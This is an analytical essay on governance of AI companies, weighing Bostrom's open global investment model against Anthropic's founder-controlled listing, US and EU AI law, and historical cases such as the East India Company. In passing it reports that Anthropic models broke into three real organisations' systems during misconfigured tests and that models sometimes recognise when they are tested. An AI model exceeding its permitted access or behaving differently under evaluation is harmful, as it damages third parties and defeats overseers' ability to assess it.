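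Anthropic's shares give people in other countries very little of the influence that Bostrom wanted them to have. If a foreign government bought every Class A share that the founders do not own, it would have 39% of the general votes and could not elect any directors without the founders' help.

The US government would face the same obstacle. It would get no control by buying Anthropic shares on the market, and a golden share would require the company's agreement. The structure protects Anthropic against anyone who tries to buy control, but a government can use law or emergency powers without winning a shareholders' vote, as the Commerce Department did when it restricted Fable 5 in June.

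Anthropic's public benefit fund, which is to hold non-voting Class N shares, is a partial counterpart to Bostrom's charitable shareholders. The trust votes but owns no stock, so it doesn't face the financial temptation that OpenAI's foundation does. However, it has no wealth of its own to hire experts or fight a long legal battle, and depends on whatever resources the company provides.

### Protection from investors

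The case for this structure is that ordinary shareholders may push an AI company to cut corners. Investors who bought at a valuation of $1.5 trillion need enormous growth to earn a good return, and a safety delay threatens that growth. Anthropic warns them that it may make decisions against their financial interests, even in the long term. As examples of its restraint, it says it limited access to Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at hacking, and has not built image or video generators. The limits on Mythos Preview are the better evidence. Anthropic says it gave up image and video models to spend its computing power on research and safety, but a company short of computing power might make the same choice for commercial reasons.

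Control by seven people is also safer than control by one. Elon Musk dominates SpaceX, which listed in June, whereas Amodei has to persuade three of his co-founders. Investors were free to reject the terms, which Anthropic put in its charter before it sold any shares to the public. Cloudflare, an internet company, instead tried to strengthen its founders' control seven years after its listing and is now defending a lawsuit in Delaware.

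Investors' consent does little to justify this arrangement, however, because most of the people an AI catastrophe would harm own no Anthropic stock. Shareholders also sometimes want more caution than management does. Meta's shareholder activists spent years asking for votes on children's safety at its annual meetings, and the company resisted them. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims about the issue. Anthropic's founders could defeat a proposal for more caution as easily as one for more profit.

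The F share makes the company safer if the founders are more careful than their investors and remain so. But it also protects the founders from owners who might object if money, competition or power changes them. Anthropic says the seven founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", but shareholders who disagree have no way to act on their view.

Shareholders have one remedy in court. Under Delaware law, those who together own at least $2 million of a listed public benefit corporation's stock can sue if directors fail to balance profit against the company's public purpose. That is about 24,000 Anthropic shares at the offer price, so a single pension fund or foreign state fund could bring a case. Such a case would be hard to win, because the law protects directors who made an informed decision and had no conflict of interest.

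### The promise to pause

Anthropic's record is a test of how well insulation preserves a commitment. In September 2023, when the company was worth about $4 billion and had no public shareholders, it published a Responsible Scaling Policy that linked the development of more capable models to stricter safeguards. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, by itbb, recalls the policy's statement that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if Anthropic's models advanced faster than its safeguards. Employees reportedly told one critic more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company like Ulysses, tied to the mast as he sailed past the sirens.

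In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the unilateral promise. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic reasoned that if careful developers stopped alone, the least careful would set the pace. That may well be right, but the company still gave up its clearest safety commitment under pressure from competitors, nine months before it had any public shareholders. A founders' majority can outvote impatient investors, but it gives Anthropic no power over what OpenAI or Google does.

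Anthropic did pause some work that summer. At the end of July it disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during badly configured tests. In a post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and had suspended its riskier reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated tasks in which models train, for several weeks. The company accepted these real setbacks even though its lead was not obviously secure. But it was responding to an accident, and the pauses covered only particular kinds of training and testing, so a company could make them while refusing to stop developing its next model.

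On 12 September Amodei wrote that an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of disaster if companies used the time for safety research. Anthropic released a new version of its Opus model ten days later. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to "pace the training and deployment of AI systems" for as long as safety required, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. He added that neither business nor political pressure would change this.

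### What investors heard about safety and competition

The prospectus is less reassuring than the speech. On thezvi's reading, Anthropic will let independent evaluators work inside the company but will not slow frontier development by itself, because it thinks the rest has to happen across the industry. Anthropic warns investors that other developers may not adopt similar safety measures, NDTV Profit reports in *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that the company also describes a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models as inherent to staying at the frontier, and says these releases drive its revenue.

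Anthropic calls safety work "resource-intensive" and says this work competes with computing power and expensive staff for limited funds. The company admits that the financial returns on safety are unclear, but it believes the market will reward trustworthy systems. The draft that Wang and Soni saw gave no figure for safety spending. Anthropic had disclosed elsewhere that safety took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July. That week may be unrepresentative, and the figure excludes salaries. It also excludes the computing used to serve customers, so safety's share of Anthropic's total computing must be smaller than 6%.

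The most worrying passages concern AI that helps to build its successors. According to thezvi, this is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at it. Yet CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic also warns that models built this way could inherit flaws that are hard to detect, and could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate them. Models also sometimes recognise a test, which limits what the company can learn from it. Anthropic therefore sees a strong competitive reason to continue the work that most needs a pause.

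Risk warnings are poor evidence of what managers intend. Lawyers write them partly to prevent lawsuits, and listing a danger does not mean a company has decided to accept it. The warnings may even make a halt easier, because investors who read that Anthropic might delay or abandon profitable products will find it harder to claim later that it misled them.

Anthropic could afford a short pause. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and the listing and private placement added about $105 billion. Of its roughly $900 billion in commitments, mostly for computing, $69.8 billion falls due within 12 months. Its reserves would cover that amount more than three times over, even if customers paid nothing. But the full commitments are nearly four times its reserves, and Anthropic can meet them only if its revenue keeps growing for years. A pause of several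 months would cost shareholders money, and one lasting several years could bankrupt the company if competitors kept releasing better models.

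## Does the model only rename existing capitalism?

Bostrom calls his model "basically the status quo", and Anthropic's listing supports that description. The company sold shares to investors in many countries while its founders kept most of the votes, and it would presumably have done the same without his paper.

That concession opens the model to a serious criticism. When the paper appeared, private companies were already racing to build AGI with international money and under light regulation. Bostrom named this arrangement and listed it alongside treaty organisations and state laboratories, as if someone had designed it. Because he leaves regulation to others and makes international agreements optional, companies can claim to follow the model already without changing anything, which gives them a respectable argument against being restrained.

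This charge is that the model contains nothing new, lends legitimacy to people who already have power, and makes later change harder. The first claim is independent of the other two, since a purely descriptive model might do no harm and a highly original one might still entrench the wrong people.

### What exists in December 2026

| Element of the model | Position in late 2026 | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|
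| Shares open to investors worldwide | Anthropic, Alphabet, Meta and xAI's owner SpaceX trade on stock exchanges. OpenAI is still private but has foreign state funds among its owners. Washington can block large Chinese stakes. | Mostly |
| Protection against expropriation | Ordinary American property law applies. AI investors have no special guarantee, and the president has talked of taking stakes. | Partly |
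| Stronger corporate governance | Anthropic has its trust and OpenAI its foundation. Six companies have promised outside audits and board committees. | Partly |
| A government framework for responsible development | The EU can restrict models in its market. Three American states have passed laws, but Congress has passed nothing comprehensive. | Partly |
| International agreements | The United States and China have agreed to hold talks and open a channel for AI incidents. They have agreed no limits on development. | Mostly missing |

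The most complete element of the model is investor ownership, which companies could arrange themselves and did because they needed money. The elements that need a legislature or a foreign government have advanced much less. Existing capitalism therefore supplies most of the ownership half of the model but little of the regulatory half.

### AI law and the White House accord

The European Union has the clearest legal powers over the most advanced models. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the part of the EU's AI Act that covers general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model, and order a company to restrict it or withdraw it from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual sales. For a company selling $40 billion a year, roughly OpenAI's rate in the third quarter, that would be $1.2 billion. But the Commission cannot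 stop a training run in California. Bostrom gives that power to the host government, which for the leading companies is the United States.

American states have mostly required disclosure. Under California's law, in force since January 2026, the largest developers must publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about what OpenAI earns in 13 minutes. A similar law in New York takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state's legislature originally voted to forbid releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version dropped that ban. Neither law requires developers to get the state's approval before releasing a model. Illinois has also passed a law on advanced AI.

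Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a single page of voluntary commitments. According to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), the companies agreed to monitor their models during training and use, set up internal teams to check the monitoring, hire outside auditors, and have independent directors review the results, but the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism.

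According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies have since agreed to hire auditors by 31 December and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January. They also "aim" to have their board committees meet by then. These steps may improve the companies' internal governance, but they are a weak substitute for a government framework, because an auditor who checks whether a company's controls work as intended has no authority to decide that the controls were designed to do too little.

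The administration has resisted binding rules. In December 2025 the president ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In February 2026 the White House wrote to Utah's senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill requiring safety plans and incident reports. The bill, which had cleared a house committee without dissent, then died in the senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Its Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, is now fighting a proposal in Congress to freeze state rules for three years, which he told a panel is "a lifetime in AI" (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

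Congress may become more willing to act. Democrats won both houses in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres strongly influenced their vote. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports support in both parties for ideas ranging from compulsory kill switches to a ban on superintelligence. But it describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain because the president's party no longer controls Congress.

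International agreement has advanced least. IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap* reports that official talks between the United States and China resumed in May after stopping in 2024. The dialogue and incident channel followed in September. They could help the two governments avoid a misunderstanding but do not restrain anyone's research.

Adopting the complete OGI model would therefore require a good deal of new law, and to that extent the claim that it contains nothing new is wrong. But Bostrom's paper gives the model's supporters very little help in choosing between a bill that requires safety reports and one that requires a licence.

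### A model that fits any rules

The LessWrong reader who wanted governments to ban harmful profits observed that a strict, expensive version of the model is "a different story" from Bostrom's.

Suppose that rules take effect only if companies accept them, and that companies have a 90% chance of accepting light rules and a 30% chance of accepting strict ones. If light rules would stop 20% of dangerous systems and strict rules 80%, the chance of stopping a given dangerous system is 18% with the light version and 24% with the strict one. A supporter who combines the acceptance rate of light rules with the effectiveness of strict rules would get 72%, far higher than the figure for either version.

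MacAskill's consortium could also be weak or strong, but he published ownership percentages, a limit on training runs and a list of decisions that need a special majority, so critics can check those details for mistakes. Bostrom could make his model testable in the same way by naming the minimum regulation it requires, such as a licence for the largest training runs and an agency with the power to stop them. People could then ask whether the companies and their investors would accept those terms.

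### Whose interests the directors serve

The same reader complained that the paper did not seriously discuss why people might dislike the status quo. Another commenter did, objecting to the model's reliance on shareholder primacy, the view or practice that a company is run primarily for its shareholders' financial benefit. In the commenter's view, a board and its shareholders would decide the fate of humanity while the law and their own finances pushed them towards much narrower goals. Corporate law developed to govern economic competition, and the commenter doubted that it was fit for a technology that could determine the future of sentient life.

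American courts have given this objection some support, though less than people often assume. In *Dodge v. Ford Motor Company* (1919), Henry Ford wanted to stop paying special dividends and spend the money on expansion and cheaper cars. The Michigan Supreme Court said that a company exists primarily for its stockholders' profit and ordered a dividend of about $19 million. But it refused to stop the expansion, because judges are not business experts. Law professor Lynn Stout argued in *The Shareholder Value Myth* (2012) that directors who avoid conflicts of interest can nearly always justify a decision as good for the company in the long run.

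A Delaware judge was stricter in *eBay v. Newmark* (2010). The founders of Craigslist, a website of mostly free classified ads, had adopted a takeover defence to preserve its public-service culture. The judge struck it down because directors of an ordinary for-profit company may not openly reject the aim of increasing its value for stockholders. OpenAI's company and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, so their directors have more freedom.

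That freedom helps the public only if directors use it. In *For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain* (2021), Lucian Bebchuk, Kobi Kastiel and Roberto Tallarita examined more than 100 sales of companies to private-equity firms in states whose laws let directors consider employees, customers and communities. The directors obtained higher prices for shareholders and often payments or jobs for executives, but they rarely negotiated for anyone else, even to protect employees from layoffs. This is a serious problem for Bostrom's reliance on directors' freedom, though a sale is unusual because shareholders' interest in the price is then at its strongest.

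In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017), the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales offer a more general version of Bostrom's hope that shareholders will care about more than money. They argue that many shareholders would accept lower profits to avoid harming other people, and that companies should let them vote on such choices.

Wide ownership might help because shareholders with smaller stakes give up less when they reject a harmful product. As a simplified example, suppose a company can earn an extra $100 million from a product that does $150 million of harm to the public. A shareholder with 1% of the company gains $1 million, while everyone else, including the other shareholders, loses a net $51 million. If her vote decides the matter, she will reject the product as long as she values a dollar lost by others at more than about two cents of her own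 money. An owner with 20% gains $20 million while others lose a net $70 million, so he will reject it only if he values a dollar lost by others at more than about 29 cents of his own.

This is a better argument for spreading votes than any that Bostrom gives. But it barely applies to existing companies, because public shareholders cannot outvote Anthropic's founders and have no part in choosing OpenAI's directors.

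### Tobacco companies, private and public

The commenter who wanted a discussion of the status quo also argued that the profit motive can corrupt a company's staff. A firm may hire people who do not mind the harm it causes, persuade others that there is no harm, or pressure the rest into silence. The commenter named tobacco and fossil fuels as classic cases, and cryptocurrency and online gambling as recent ones.

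In 2006 a US federal judge found that the major cigarette companies had deceived the public for about 50 years about the dangers of smoking. Philip Morris had many shareholders around the world during much of that time, but this did not stop it from misleading people.

The tobacco example also supports Bostrom's reply that public bodies have the same problem. The world's largest cigarette maker is China's state monopoly, so public ownership does not by itself stop an organisation from selling a deadly product. Bostrom also suggests that a company that fears public resentment has a business reason to offer free tools or support scientific research. That would encourage it to do good where the public can see it, but would do little to protect against a danger that only its engineers understand.

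The commenter asked whether measures of corruption could settle which sector is worse. Bostrom doubted that academic research would help, and thought the answer might depend on how much one trusts the particular people likely to run a company or a government programme. This is sensible, but it gives no lasting reason to prefer companies, since a new president or chief executive could reverse the comparison.

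### Giving the companies a better argument

Wei Dai, who also objected to the rewards for early investors, had thought it crazy to criticise Bostrom and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen together. After reading the paper, he thought the criticism worth addressing because Bostrom's position appeared to suit Andreessen's interests so well.

An argument can suit rich investors and still be correct. A more substantial worry is that the model makes ownership look like representation. The LessWrong moderator who promoted the paper praised distributing voting shares as a rough approximation of global democracy, but the poorest half of humanity could afford hardly any of those votes. Another commenter called the ability to accumulate capital a "terrifyingly arbitrary" way to choose who holds such power. Elections and party promotions don't reliably select wise people either, but voters can at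 least remove a government without buying anything.

In *The Code of Capital* (2019), law professor Katharina Pistor argues that private wealth depends on legal devices such as property, contract and the corporation, which states create and enforce. On this view, a government that promises to leave AGI Corp's owners alone is giving them something valuable, and it can reasonably ask them to accept strict safety rules in return.

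Critics can also use the model to embarrass people in power, since Anthropic clearly falls short of Bostrom's ideal of widely spread votes. An official could use his five elements as a list of what the companies and the government have yet to do. The companies therefore have an obvious reason to prefer that people cite only the status quo, which makes them look good, rather than the full version, which shows where they fall short.

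### Temporary arrangements that last

Bostrom expects people to "feel and negotiate" their way forward "one tentative step at a time". The commenter who raised shareholder primacy thought Bostrom's stopgap would become permanent, because the AGI company would be powerful enough to prevent the next step.

Social scientists call this path dependence, meaning that early choices make some later choices much more expensive or difficult. Bebchuk and Mark Roe applied the idea to companies in *A Theory of Path Dependence in Corporate Ownership and Governance* (1999). People who control a company under its existing structure can often block a better one, and they can use their wealth and influence to keep the laws that favour them.

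Suppose a founder owns 10% of a company's shares and has all the votes. The company's shares are worth $80 billion in total, and control is worth another $20 billion to him, so his position is worth $28 billion. If giving up control would raise the total value of the shares to $110 billion, his own would be worth only $11 billion, so he refuses. The other shareholders would gain $27 billion and could in principle pay him the $17 billion he would lose, but thousands of them would have to agree to the payment.

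Governments do sometimes break up powerful companies with many owners. AT&T had about three million shareholders when an antitrust settlement split it up in 1984. The shareholders kept their shares and received shares in seven new regional telephone companies, so they had little reason to fight the split. This suggests that widely held companies are easier to reorganise than to close. A later government could probably divide AGI Corp in the same way, but a permanent halt would leave its shareholders with nothing comparable.

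### The East India Company, 1600 to 1858

The English East India Company had private shareholders, a state-granted monopoly and, eventually, close state control. Elizabeth I chartered it in 1600 and gave it the exclusive right to English trade east of the Cape of Good Hope. Investors, many of them living in Amsterdam, traded its stock in London. In 1765, after its private army had defeated local rulers, it gained the right to collect taxes in Bengal. It kept collecting taxes a few years later during a famine that killed millions. Its shareholders had raised their dividend to 12.5%, and by 1772 it needed a government rescue. Parliament then took control in stages.

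| Year | What Parliament did |
|---|---|
| 1773 | Lent the company £1.4 million, limited its dividend, named a governor-general and council for Bengal, and made the directors show ministers their letters about Indian government |
| 1784 | Created a Board of Control, whose members could rewrite the directors' orders on government, war and revenue |
| 1813 | Ended the monopoly of trade with India, but left the company the China and tea trades |
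| 1833 | Ended the company's trade altogether and left it to govern India for the Crown |
| 1853 | Let the Crown appoint six of the 18 directors |
| 1858 | Transferred the government of India to the Crown after the rebellion of 1857 |

In the early stages, property rights worked as Bostrom hopes, with troubling results. In 1783 the politician Charles James Fox proposed transferring the East India Company's powers to commissioners chosen by Parliament. The company protested that this violated its chartered rights, and many members of Parliament owned its stock. Edmund Burke replied that the company's charter created power and a monopoly, whereas Magna Carta restrained power. Fox's bill passed the Commons but failed in the Lords after George III intervened against it, and Parliament passed a milder act in 1784.

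Shareholders also profited from the company's decline. In 1833 Parliament guaranteed them £630,000 a year, 10.5% on £6 million of stock, and charged it to Indian taxpayers. The payments continued after the company lost control of India, until the government bought out the shareholders in 1874 at twice the face value of their stock. Investors kept their money while officials took over the decisions, roughly as Bostrom would want. The Indians who paid for this had no vote in the company or in Parliament.

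State control alone did not protect Indians either. A famine that began in 1876, under Crown rule, killed more than five million people. This supports Bostrom's demand that critics compare a company with the government that would actually replace it.

Fixed-term privileges like the company's would improve his model. The company's privileges usually ran for 20 years in this period, so Parliament could end the monopolies in 1813 and 1833 by declining to renew them, without confiscating anything. A government could likewise give AGI Corp a renewable three-year licence and set in advance the price for buying out its shareholders. Investors would know the terms when they bought, and the temporary arrangement would have a definite end.

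The comparison with the East India Company fails on time and physical power. Britain took 85 years to move from its first serious regulation of the Company to full control, while AGI might allow only a few years. Letters between London and Calcutta took months, whereas officials today could work inside an AI company's offices. In the early nineteenth century, the Company had a larger army than Britain's own. No AI company has a comparable force, but a future system might give its owner similar power without soldiers. Parliament could repeatedly intervene after disasters because Britain itself had survived them, but no country could count on surviving an AI catastrophe.

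### Opposing nationalisation

The best answer to the charge that the model only renames existing capitalism is that defending a familiar arrangement can be a substantive position when other people want to abolish it. Bostrom says that favouring his model may matter most as a reason to resist proposals, such as nationalisation, that would move the world further from it. In 2026, a supporter of the model has grounds to oppose Ackerman's call to nationalise the AI companies and Senator Sanders's plan for the government to take half of their stock.

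The model is vague about what the public can expect, though it is precise about what investors can. The things it definitely excludes, such as nationalisation, are mostly things a government might do to shareholders. Companies must sell shares widely and govern themselves more strictly than usual, but they could meet those conditions while founders held nearly all the votes and the law required little more than safety reports.

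Bostrom's demand for a comparison with feasible rivals is fair, but feasibility can change quickly. In mid-2025 public stakes in the AI companies looked unlikely, but a year later the president was openly considering them. Influential people also affect what is feasible when they call a proposal unrealistic.

Bostrom's comparisons also omit the alternative closest to his proposal, in which the existing companies keep their private shareholders, a federal agency licenses their largest training runs, and investors get no guarantees beyond ordinary law. This would preserve most of the practical advantages he claims, including private funding and established corporate law. Anthropic's listing suggests that companies can attract money without special guarantees, though guarantees might still reassure foreign governments and make it harder for an American president to seize AGI. Someone who fears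 that seizure more than an uncontrollable company has good reason to prefer Bostrom's proposal.
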